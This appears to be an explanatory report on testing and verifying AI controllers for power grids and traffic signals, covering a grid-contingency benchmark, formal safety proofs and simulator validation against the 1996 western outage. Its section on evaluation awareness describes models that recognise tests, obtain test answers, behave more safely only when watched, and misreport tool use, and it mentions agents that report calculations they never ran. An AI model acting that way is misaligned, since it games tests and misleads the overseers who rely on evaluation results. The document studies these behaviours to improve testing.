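The experiment used the IEEE 39-bus test grid with eight versions of its load and production. Any two of 46 lines and transformers could fail together, giving 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could check at most 80 pairs and had to submit a ranked list of up to 20. At the 3.6 milliseconds per check that Mai and colleagues measured on a grid of this size, a script could check all 1,035 pairs in less than four seconds. The limit of 80 simulates the constraint on a larger grid, where a full search would take too long.

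The agent receives public data about the grid and six tools:

- One summarises the case, including the size of the network and the remaining budget.
- Two rank the pairs by quick estimates. The first uses the present load on the lines that would fail, and the second uses line outage distribution factors.
- One, called *validate*, solves the DC power flow for chosen pairs. Only this tool uses up the budget and creates evidence.
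- One shifts production between power stations within set limits.
- One submits the final report.

At each turn the model writes one structured command. An adapter program checks the command, runs the tool, logs the result and returns it to the model. The adapter repairs some formatting mistakes but counts them.

After the agent submits, a *hidden evaluator* calculates the severity of all 1,035 pairs and compares the 20 worst with the agent's list. Severity is the sum of the overloads beyond each line's emergency limit, plus a penalty if the grid splits. The main score is

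$$R_{\text{evid}} = \frac{\text{worst 20 pairs that the agent both checked and submitted}}{20}$$

A separate score counts how many of the 20 worst pairs the agent checked, whether or not it submitted them, so an agent can score well on searching and poorly on reporting.

Mylonas and colleagues compared the language models with simple scripts that had the same tools and budget. These are averages over the eight versions of the grid:

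| Agent | Pairs checked | Worst 20 found | Worst 20 found and submitted | Severity of worst pair found, as share of true worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: most heavily loaded lines | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% | 100% |
| Script: mix of three rankings | 80 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Script: distribution factors | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Script: random pairs | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Script: best-connected points | 80 | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |
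| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 83.0% |

The best language model, GPT-5.5, found an average of 6 of the 20 worst pairs (30%). A script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found about 10, and GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced the same ranking. GPT-5.5's results varied widely, and with only eight runs, the 95% range for its average is roughly 11% to 49%. Each run used a different version of the grid, so the variation could come from the grid's state, the model's randomness, or both.

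Qwen3.5 followed the instructions without a mistake but scored the same as the script that used distribution factors, apparently because it only checked the top of that tool's ranking. The ranking was barely better than chance, possibly because distribution factors do not describe outages that split the grid, which the severity score penalises.

About 14% of the pairs Command-R checked were among the worst 20, close to the best script's 13%, but it stopped after 19 checks on average and submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. Scoring only the final answers would have made its search look nearly worthless. Mistral-Nemo always submitted a report, but it used only about a third of its budget and repeatedly asked for checks it had already made.

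None of the language models tried to make the grid safer, although they all had the tool for shifting production. One script did use it and reduced the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by 7.7%.

Some of the measures are less informative than they look. Random checking, for example, found a pair 93% as severe as the true worst. The benchmark defines a *false-safe rate* as the share of dangerous pairs missing from the checked and submitted list, and it counts the most severe 5% of pairs, or 52, as dangerous. Since a report can hold only 20 pairs, even a perfect report would score about 62%. Leaving a pair off a short list is also a much milder error than telling an operator that the pair is harmless.

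The test uses a DC model, so an agent with a perfect score could still miss a danger like the one in Iberia. Mylonas and colleagues describe the test as a pilot and do not intend it as a final ranking of models. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### Why the evaluator needs its own grid

A language model can write a convincing report about a calculation it never ran. PowerAgentBench-SS demonstrates this with a script that submits the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines without checking any. Many of the script's entries are probably right, since the same ranking produced the best score in the table, but it scores zero because the log contains no evidence for them. If an agent reports that a change in production removes an overload, the evaluator applies the change and solves the power flow again, so no other language model has to judge the report.

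The evaluator must also keep the test answers away from the agent. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where a model recognised a test and obtained the answers. The public version of PowerAgentBench-SS may calculate the full ranking on the user's own computer, which is safe if the agent can act only through the six tools. For agents that can run code or read files, Mylonas and colleagues provide for a sealed version that keeps the answers and the scoring program on another machine.

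An evaluator that recalculates the physics can still miss the agent's error if it starts from the same wrong data. In the triangle from the section on grid simulation, each line has a limit of 70 MW. If the operator's records wrongly list the limit as 90 MW, the agent will conclude that the detour could carry all 90 MW after the direct line fails, and that the grid is therefore N-1 secure. A safety check that uses the same records will give the same result, and only an evaluator with the true limit will find the 20 MW overload.

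Attacks as well as clerical errors can cause language-model operators to fail. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a safety check can approve unsafe actions when it relies on the same corrupted data as the agent. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile messages could cause language-model agents in a simulated nuclear control room to lose safety functions.

A test should keep at least two versions of the grid. The simulator and the evaluator use the true version, while the agent and its safety checks receive only the measurements and records a control room would have. A perturbation agent can alter those measurements and records without changing the true grid. Scores should depend on what happens to the true grid, such as a line overloading or a customer losing power, because the agent's log may look normal and the safety check may approve an action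 even when something goes wrong. PowerAgentBench-SS gives its agents accurate data, so its scores do not cover failures caused by inaccurate data.

### Language models on traffic signals

Language models could help control traffic signals when useful information arrives as text. A controller that reads only queue lengths cannot use a police message that a crash has closed the left lane until 17:00. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) is a paper on adding a language model to signal control for unforeseen incidents. Scenarios for testing such a system need to include the messages as well as the crashes, and some of the messages should be late, vague or wrong.

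Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, used the SUMO traffic simulator to test a signal controller that includes a language model. A neural network predicts short-term traffic, the language model reasons about which signal phase to choose, and a filter removes choices that break safety rules. Shi compared this system with fixed timings, a rule-based controller and a controller that used the predictions without a language model. The tests covered balanced traffic, traffic that was heavier in one direction, and sudden surges. The full system improved traffic flow, especially when demand changed unexpectedly, and no rule violations remained after filtering.

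A lack of violations is evidence that the filter worked, but not that the language model made safe choices. A tester should also report how many choices the filter blocked. If it blocked one in three, safety depends almost entirely on the filter and the data it uses. Shi similarly recommends using the model for constrained decision support instead of letting it control the lights directly.

Response time matters even more at a traffic junction than on a power grid. In SUMO-RL, a controller chooses a signal phase every five seconds. If a language model takes 12 seconds to answer, two more decisions come due before its first answer arrives, and that answer is based on queues that may have cleared. A fair test would keep the simulation running during those 12 seconds and let a simple backup program control the lights.

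### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Language models can often recognise that they are being tested, whereas a controller that sees only flows and voltages can exploit quirks of a simulator but has no concept of a test. This recognition can invalidate a measured failure rate in a way that more runs will not correct. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in 1 of 100 episodes it classifies as real and in 1 of 10,000 it classifies as tests, and it recognises 95% of the simulated episodes as tests. The measured rate would be about 6 in 10,000, roughly 17 times too low.

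*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked them to tell which was which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. More capable models have appeared since. The scores are inexact because every model rated records produced by Claude models as more real, whatever they contained.

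*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gap. GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. How easily a model recognises a test evidently depends heavily on which tests and conversations a study compares.

Both studies asked the model directly, and Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. *SayDo* (2026) is closer to infrastructure because it tests models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they wrote that they suspected a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely mentioned that the surroundings were simulated, although the images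 did not look like photographs.

Written remarks about being tested are an incomplete measure of a model's suspicion, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade news site Forkast. The newer model may suspect tests less often or write about its suspicions less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones.

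Anthropic also looks at internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit records, signs that the model regarded the situation as a test were connected to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figures do not measure whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

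### Which way the behaviour changes

Some models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking shortcuts, and it took one in 34% of runs. The share fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

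In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may have looked both more artificial and more obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the instruction. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion did not appear to change the outcomes systematically.

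In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated aim was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

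A tester cannot correct a simulated failure rate by assuming that models always behave better in tests. The wording of the task deserves as much attention as the realism of the simulated grid. An agent asked to "find the most dangerous outages" can infer that the test is about security. In a control room, an operator might ask only whether a line can be taken out for maintenance at 14:00, and the agent would have to notice for itself that doing so would leave the grid one fault away from a blackout.

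### What gives a simulation away, and how far realism helps

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses three categories of clue that a model is being tested: the format of the task, benchmarks familiar from the model's training, and a context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. Williams and colleagues examined GPT-5.2's reasoning and found that the model relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

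Grid tests contain all three kinds of clue. The 39-bus and 118-bus IEEE grids appear in many papers, so a model may recognise one from its line data. A fixed allowance of 80 checks looks like an exam rule, and a major fault every day looks like a test of emergency response. Testers can rename the substations, use an unfamiliar network and include long quiet periods, but these changes remove only the clues the testers have thought of.

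Williams and colleagues avoided most clues that would reveal a test by starting from real conversations with an existing model. They removed everything after a user's message and let a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 then identified the conversation as a test about as rarely as in real use, with all three measures within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

Tools were harder to imitate. With recorded coding work by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the responses that the tools would have given. Another model then had to tell the real continuation from the simulated one, and it mistook the simulation for reality in only 11.6% of cases. The share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that would mean pure guessing, once the simulator had four more resources:

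- the original conversation
- the files as they were at the time
- a database of earlier tool responses
- read-only access to network services.

Predictions could be inaccurate even when the conversations were realistic. Most predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was a difference between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

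A grid operator could adapt this method by restoring the archived state of the network and the messages from a real shift, up to the moment someone asked for help. A power-flow program could then supply many of the tool responses that a language model had to invent in the coding test. But the operator would need records of people working with an earlier agent, and few control rooms have them. Replacing a single reply would reveal little about an agent that manages the grid through a storm for several hours. Even a million recorded conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

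Testers can at least measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on recognising the test. They can run the same scenarios with and without a sentence saying they are a safety test, and compare how often the agent acts dangerously. About 30 runs of each version would usually reveal a difference as large as Fable 5.2's. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each, so the comparison may miss a real difference in the rare failures that matter most on a grid.

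## Proving safety over a model instead of sampling scenarios

A test covers only the scenarios that someone runs. The alternative is to describe the network in equations, define which of its states are unsafe, and prove that the controller avoids them under every condition in a stated range. Such a proof can cover infinitely many scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of, but only for a network that behaves as the equations describe.

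### The form of the guarantee

The web page ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme on such proofs. ARIA is a British government agency that funds research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, proposes deploying an AI system only after someone has proved that

$$P(\text{unsafe course of events} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in \mathcal{I}$$

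Here $C$ is one possible environment and $\mathcal{I}$ is the family of all environments that the developers consider plausible.

The controller in the earlier example can handle the loss of either of two lines in a storm but not both. If each line fails independently, with a probability between 1% and 2%, the probability of a blackout is at most 0.02², or 4 in 10,000, for every environment in the family. If the family also includes storms in which one fault makes the other more likely, the bound rises to 2%, because the two lines might always fail together.

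In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems help write the model and search for the proof, and people audit the model and the definition of harm. A small, verified program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a *gatekeeper*.

### A proof for one frequency-control loop

One way to prove safety is to calculate the *reachable set*, which contains every state the network could get into. Here is an invented example for a small grid. Let $x$ be the difference between the frequency and its normal value, in hertz, and let $d$ be the amount by which consumption exceeds the forecast, in megawatts. A controller adds 100 MW for every hertz the frequency falls:

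$$200\,\dot{x} = -100\,x - d, \qquad -20 \le d \le 20$$

The 200 represents the grid's inertia. A state is unsafe if the frequency is more than 0.5 Hz from normal.

If the frequency starts at its normal value, the largest possible deviation after $t$ seconds is $0.2\,(1 - e^{-t/2})$ Hz, which is 0.08 Hz after one second, 0.13 Hz after two, and never more than 0.2 Hz. At 0.2 Hz below normal, the controller adds 20 MW, which covers the largest possible shortage, so the frequency cannot fall further. The same argument applies above normal. This proves the controller safe for every pattern of consumption within the range, however long it lasts.

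Real power stations take time to respond. If the output follows its target with a lag of five seconds, a sudden 20 MW rise in consumption lowers the frequency by 0.37 Hz, which a tester would pass. But the reachable set now extends to 0.72 Hz, because the effects of fluctuations in consumption that match the rhythm of the grid's oscillation add up. For example, if consumption is 20 MW below forecast for 10.5 seconds and then 20 MW above it for 6.3 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.60 Hz, a failure that simulations of single sudden steps would miss.

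*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) calculates reachable sets for a modified version of the 39-point test grid. The method separates the oscillating and non-oscillating parts of the grid's motion and encloses each in a simple shape. Sets that cover several seconds take about 0.1 seconds to compute. They are deliberately too large, so they contain every reachable state and some unreachable ones. The grid model is therefore safe if the set contains no unsafe states, but an overlap is inconclusive because the unsafe states in the set may be unreachable.

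The equations used by Ajeyemi and colleagues, like those used by Almada and colleagues, hold every voltage fixed, so a proof based on them could not rule out an overvoltage.

### Why large grids are hard

The most direct method divides the range of each variable into intervals and checks every combination. In Ajeyemi and colleagues' model, each generator has three variables, which are its angle, its frequency and its turbine's output. With ten intervals per variable, one generator has 1,000 combinations and ten generators have $10^{30}$. Enclosing the reachable states in simple shapes avoids this growth, but the shapes may also take in so many unreachable states that the method can't prove safety.

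Relays make the problem worse because each disconnection changes the equations. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) finds that researchers have used only a few methods to compute reachable sets for grid models with such jumps. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) mentions another approach, splitting the grid into parts and analysing them separately. The analysis of each part must then allow for anything the neighbouring parts might do, which again loosens the result.

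Neural networks have their own version of this problem. Suppose a network predicts the flow on a line as

$$f = 40 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 10)$$

where $x$ is between 0 and 30 and the line's limit is 60 MW. A quick calculation that treats the two neurons separately takes the first at its highest, 30, and the second at its lowest, 0. The resulting bound of 70 MW is too high to prove anything. Splitting the problem at $x = 10$ settles it. Below 10 the second neuron is off and the flow is at most 50 MW, and above 10 the two neurons cancel and the flow is exactly 50 MW.

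Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 750 of them has up to $2^{750}$ cases. Verification programs rule out most cases in groups, but they can still run out of time.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid, for every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. For networks that predict every voltage, the table compares the worst breach of a voltage limit in 5,000 random test cases with the upper bound the verifier proved for such breaches, both as a percentage of nominal voltage. The last two columns are for networks trained with a penalty for a high bound.

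| Grid | Ordinary training: worst sampled | Ordinary training: proved bound | Training with bounds: worst sampled | Training with bounds: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 points | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 points | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 points | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 points | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the sampled value and the bound. A bound of 5,300% mostly reflects how loose the calculation is. The improved bound of 35% is much more informative but still far too high for a control room, since it would allow a 400 kV line to be 140 kV outside its limits.

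Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operating constraints for such networks on large grids. Verification here means that they found a bound for every type of constraint, not that the networks satisfied them all. The 57-point grid was the only one on which they proved that the predicted flows stay within the line limits.

Even that result applies only to the predicted grid state, which may not match the demand it is supposed to serve. On the 793-point grid, the better-verified network's active power was off by about 15% on average at individual loads. A second type of network predicts only the generators' settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow solver, which guarantees that supply and demand balance. But the verifier cannot analyze the solver's iterations, so it cannot bound the line flows.

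None of these results covers a learned controller that runs a large grid for a week. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work the limits that link one time step to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes instead to train AI to find *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, like the observation that a 0.2 Hz drop triggers 20 MW of extra power.

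Another way to avoid the difficulty of verifying a learned controller is to verify a simple backup controller instead. In a design that Dalrymple cites, a program checks before each action that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. This design is stronger than Malik's runtime check, which could only replace a bad action with no action.

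### ARIA's work on small devices

SAGEflex, one of the programme's application projects, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. It studied how to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. Learned controllers could do this, but the industry has not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The project planned to produce a series of test problems of increasing size and software for training and testing controllers, and to extend that software to ARIA's gatekeeper.

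*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a small neural network for each device on a local grid. Every 15 minutes, each network makes a decision using only local information, such as the electricity price and the voltage at its own connection, without communicating with the others. During training, a program solves the full AC power flow and calculates how each device's action affects the voltages, so the networks learn to stay within the limits. The test problems have 10, 100 and 1,000 devices. The largest has 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators, but no vehicle chargers. Training its 1,000 networks took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

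Over 31 days in January that Zhou and colleagues had kept out of the training data, the devices cost about 12% less to run than under a simple baseline. On one of those days, networks trained without the voltage information pushed the voltage past its limit by 3.6% of the nominal value. With the information, the excess fell to just under 1%, while costs rose by 6%. These are good results for coordination, but because the networks still exceeded the limit that day, no one can prove that they always respect it. At most, one could prove a bound on how large or how frequent the violations are.

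PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other key output, a learned controller that lets AI data centres help steady the grid's frequency, but does not list a safety proof.

### What ARIA changed

ARIA meanwhile cancelled its plan to pay a special team to train AI models for this work, and moved the £18 million to tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he no longer saw much value in such a team because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and ordinary ones would soon have many of the same abilities.

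It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. The new priority is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Ammann says another reason for the revision is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Her plan still lists energy among possible later applications, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

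The decision leaves ARIA with no dedicated funding call for its original aim of deploying a physical controller with a quantitative guarantee. None of the reasons for the decision was a finding that proofs fail on grids.

### Can anyone trust the model?

Dalrymple's main argument for proofs is that passing a test gives very little confidence about conditions outside the test, and that even skilled attackers cannot try everything. The argument is most convincing for deliberate attacks and for language-model agents, whose possible inputs nobody can list. It is less convincing for random faults with known frequencies, because the sampling bounds described earlier also cover untested scenarios from the same distribution.

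The main objection is that a proof is only as good as its model and its definition of harm. According to Dalrymple, one of the claims the programme set out to challenge is that nobody can formally specify real-world safety.

The Iberian blackout shows how a model can be wrong. A controller could have been correctly proved safe for every grid in which all plants follow the rules on relay settings, but the proof would not have applied to Spain, where many plants did not follow them. A proof could cover wrong settings only if someone thought to include them in the model, and then there might be no controller that could be proved safe for every grid in it.

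Defining harm is just as difficult. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. On a power grid, this could be far too lenient. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, doing nothing usually led to an early blackout. A controller that blacked out the same customers in the same scenarios would add no harm by this definition. Grid operators would need to compare the AI with their current staff and software instead.

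To address the first problem, Dalrymple would start with applications where the science is well understood and the difficulty lies in the number of parts. Power flow fits this description much better than the settings of thousands of privately owned inverters. He also wants people to audit every change to the model, and a monitor to check during operation whether measurements still agree with it. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions.

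Proofs and simulated tests both rely on a model, so that reliance is not a reason to prefer simulation. The main disadvantage of proofs is that they usually need a simpler model, which leaves out more of the real network. Their advantage is that their assumptions have to be explicit, so an auditor can challenge one such as "consumption is never more than 20 MW from the forecast".

### Checking the model and reusing its failures

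Simulation and measurement can show that a model is wrong. Ajeyemi and colleagues compare their reachable sets with an electromagnetic transient simulation, which includes the voltage controls and fast electronics that their equations omit. If a simulated or measured frequency leaves the set under conditions the model is supposed to cover, the model or its assumed limits must be wrong. In the frequency-control example, a recorded drop of 0.37 Hz would expose the missing five-second lag, because the model without that lag allows a drop of at most 0.2 Hz. Measurements that stay inside the set are weaker evidence, since the worst case may not have happened yet.

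Verification tools can also produce *counterexamples*, specific conditions under which the controller fails in the model, such as the 17-second consumption pattern above. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for conditions of this kind, applied to neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. An optimisation program looks for the demand and fire risks that force the grid to cut off the most customers, even after operators adjust the power stations as well as they can.

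They tried this with four neural networks on each of three grids. In all 12 cases, the program found a worse outcome than the worst of 100 random samples, with 1.1 to 3.6 times as much demand cut off. Each search took about half a minute or less. On the smallest grid, the worst conditions for the largest network combined high active power demand with low reactive power demand. Engineers would normally expect high reactive demand to be the danger, so they might not have written this scenario.

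Chevalier and colleagues compared their program with one hundred random samples, which is an easy standard to beat, and not with the search methods described earlier. Their result is also a lower bound on the worst-case damage in the model, whereas Giraud and colleagues give upper bounds, so the worst case could be more severe than the one Chevalier and colleagues found.

Testers can rerun each counterexample in a more detailed simulator. If the controller fails there too, they have found a fault to fix and a scenario to repeat with every new version. If it doesn't fail, the simple model was probably too pessimistic, and comparing the two runs shows which part of the model to improve. Dalrymple suggests adding counterexamples to the controller's training. Testers should then hold some out so they can test the controller on cases it hasn't seen, just as they need opponents it has never faced.

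## Whether simulated results hold on real infrastructure

Engineers can check a simulator against past events. They set it to the state of the real network just before a disturbance, feed in the recorded faults and switching in the same order, and compare the simulated voltages, flows and frequency with the measurements. The power industry learned how much this *validation by replay* matters when its standard model could not reproduce a large outage in western North America.

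### The outage of 10 August 1996

*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructed the outage from recordings. That afternoon the Pacific Northwest was sending a great deal of power south to California, and two 500 kV lines were already out of service.

At 15:42:37, another 500 kV line, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to the remaining lines, loading some smaller ones to 115% of their thermal limits, and voltages fell along the lower Columbia River. Five minutes later, a faulty relay disconnected one of the smaller lines and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect one after another because their protection malfunctioned while the generators were running hard to hold up the voltage.

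Power and voltage across the region began to swing about once every four seconds. Automatic controls raised the output of other plants to replace McNary's, but most of the increase came from farther up the river and added to the load on the strained lines. The swings grew, and the main AC lines to California disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary generator did. The western grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

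Kosterev and colleagues first replayed these events in the standard model, which combined data from each utility. In the simulation, the swings died out, the voltage did not decline, and the frequency fell only 60% as far as it had in reality.

The *damping ratio*, $\zeta$, measures how fast such swings fade. Each swing is roughly $e^{-2\pi\zeta}$ times as large as the one before. In the standard model the ratio was 8.1%, so each swing would have been about 40% smaller than the last. On the real grid the ratio had fallen to −7.62% by the end, so each swing was about 60% larger than the last.

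Kosterev and colleagues then made five changes to the model:

- They added the detailed controls of the DC line to Los Angeles, whose power began to swing when the AC voltage was low.
- They added automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations' output after a loss and which such simulations normally leave out.
- They stopped large steam plants from responding at once, because their boilers can take minutes to raise output.
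- They added the slower voltage controls and limits of the plants along the lower Columbia, including one plant where an operator had cut the reactive power output.
- They represented air conditioners and irrigation pumps as motors, where the standard model had used a load simply proportional to voltage.

After the first four changes, the simulated grid was still steadier than the real one. With all five, the two agreed closely:

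| Stage | Recorded | Simulated with all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After other plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

In a discussion published with the paper, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pointed out that a working group had reported nearly all of these modelling problems some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the group's recommendations had been approved but not implemented. After the outage, the council that coordinates the western grid required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate its models, according to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

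### Why a good replay is not enough for a new controller

Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs, a Canadian engineering firm, also reproduced the outage, but with different changes to the model. They left out the motors and assumed that more of the load drew constant power whatever the voltage, which sharply reduced the damping. Kosterev and colleagues objected that the team had ignored what customers were running that day, and that a model fitted to one set of conditions may fail in others.

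The two teams also disagreed about what would have prevented the outage. In Powertech's model, an extra capacitor at John Day raised the damping ratio only from −3.2% to −2.7%, so the swings would still have grown. Adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in southern California removed the swings in the same model. In Kosterev and colleagues' studies, extra capacitors at John Day, Hanford and Fort Rock could have prevented the outage. Replaying the recordings cannot settle the question, because none of these remedies was in use on 10 August.

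A new controller creates the same problem whenever it does something the operators did not do. Suppose a district consumes 100 MW at normal voltage, and the records contain only voltages within 2% of normal. One model assumes that the load draws constant power, and another assumes that it draws constant current. At 98% of normal voltage, the models predict 100 MW and 98 MW, a difference that ordinary changes in demand would hide. Both models therefore pass the replay. But if a new controller lets the voltage fall to 85%, they predict 100 MW and 85 MW, so at least one of them is badly wrong about the load under that controller.

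Learned controllers are especially likely to reach states for which few or no recordings exist. The 2026 competition entry that kept three lines disconnected to avoid attacks, for example, would have run a real grid in a layout that its operators might never have recorded. According to slides published by NASPI (2013), an industry group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, engineers can tune load models to explain past events, but the models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

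Testers can reduce the problem by tuning a model on some events and checking it on others. They can also deliberately disturb the grid slightly. Bonneville began a project in which an operator makes a small step change in the current on the DC line, and computers calculate the grid's damping from the response. Such a test provides data on the grid's present state, but nobody would deliberately push a public grid close to collapse to validate a model under those conditions.

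### Where the gap comes from

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the real network. Some of its causes are easiest to see at a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) built a *digital twin* of the reactor, described in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. A digital twin is a model of one particular system that updates continually with that system's measurements.

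The twin includes a neural network that predicts how neutrons are distributed in the core. Its predictions differed by 3.6% on average from the detailed simulation that supplied its training data, but by 17.8% from measurements in the real core. Some of the larger error may be due to where the measurements were taken, since the network was least accurate near the edges of the core. Even so, checking the network only against the simulation would have understated its error at the measured points by a factor of about five.

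The reactor and the 1996 outage together provide an example of each common cause:

| Cause | Example | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | The 1996 model let large steam plants respond at once | Repeat the test over a range of plausible values |
| Noise | Reflections disturbed a sensor that tracked a reactor rod | Add errors like those of real sensors |
| Delay | Encrypting and sending the reactor's data took 390 milliseconds | Delay measurements and commands by different amounts |
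| Missing equipment | The 1996 model had no automatic generation control | Test in a second simulator that includes it |
| People's reactions | An operator cut one plant's reactive power in 1996 | Vary how operators or drivers respond |

Adding noise or varying a parameter covers only the errors the tester thought of. A second simulator, written by other people, may include something the tester forgot.

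*grid2op-scenario*, from the EU project AI4REALNET, has grids of 36 and 118 substations. Each has a "sim2real" version that uses the same production and consumption data but adds noise to what the controller observes. On the smaller grid, developers can also train a controller with a fast power-flow solver and evaluate it with a more precise one. The project planned to use its perturbation agents there too. The design has no published results so far. These tests would reveal a controller that depends on exact readings or on one solver's approximations. However, both solvers calculate steady states, so a controller could pass and still cause growing swings like those of 1996.

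### Traffic signals in a second simulator

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive measurements of the gap for traffic signals. They trained controllers in the CityFlow simulator and tested them in a second simulator, SUMO, which stood in for real streets. They tested on ten road networks at five locations in the United States, Germany and China.

The researchers first adjusted the simulated vehicles until a controller performed similarly in CityFlow and SUMO. The remaining differences in average travel time were between 0.3 and 19 seconds. These were small compared with the gaps of hundreds or thousands of seconds they later measured, but not always small compared with the length of the trip. At a single junction in Cologne, the average trip took 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO before they introduced any error.

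They then changed one aspect of the SUMO version at a time, in 33 settings, and tried 18 countermeasures:

| What changed | Settings | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller sees | Noise, failed detectors, detection ranges of 10 to 100 metres | Estimating the true readings, though not on every network |
| When actions take effect | Delays of 20 to 60 seconds | Predicting the traffic at the moment the light will change |
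| Which phase changes are legal | Rules from real American signal plans | Training with varied rules and replacing illegal choices |
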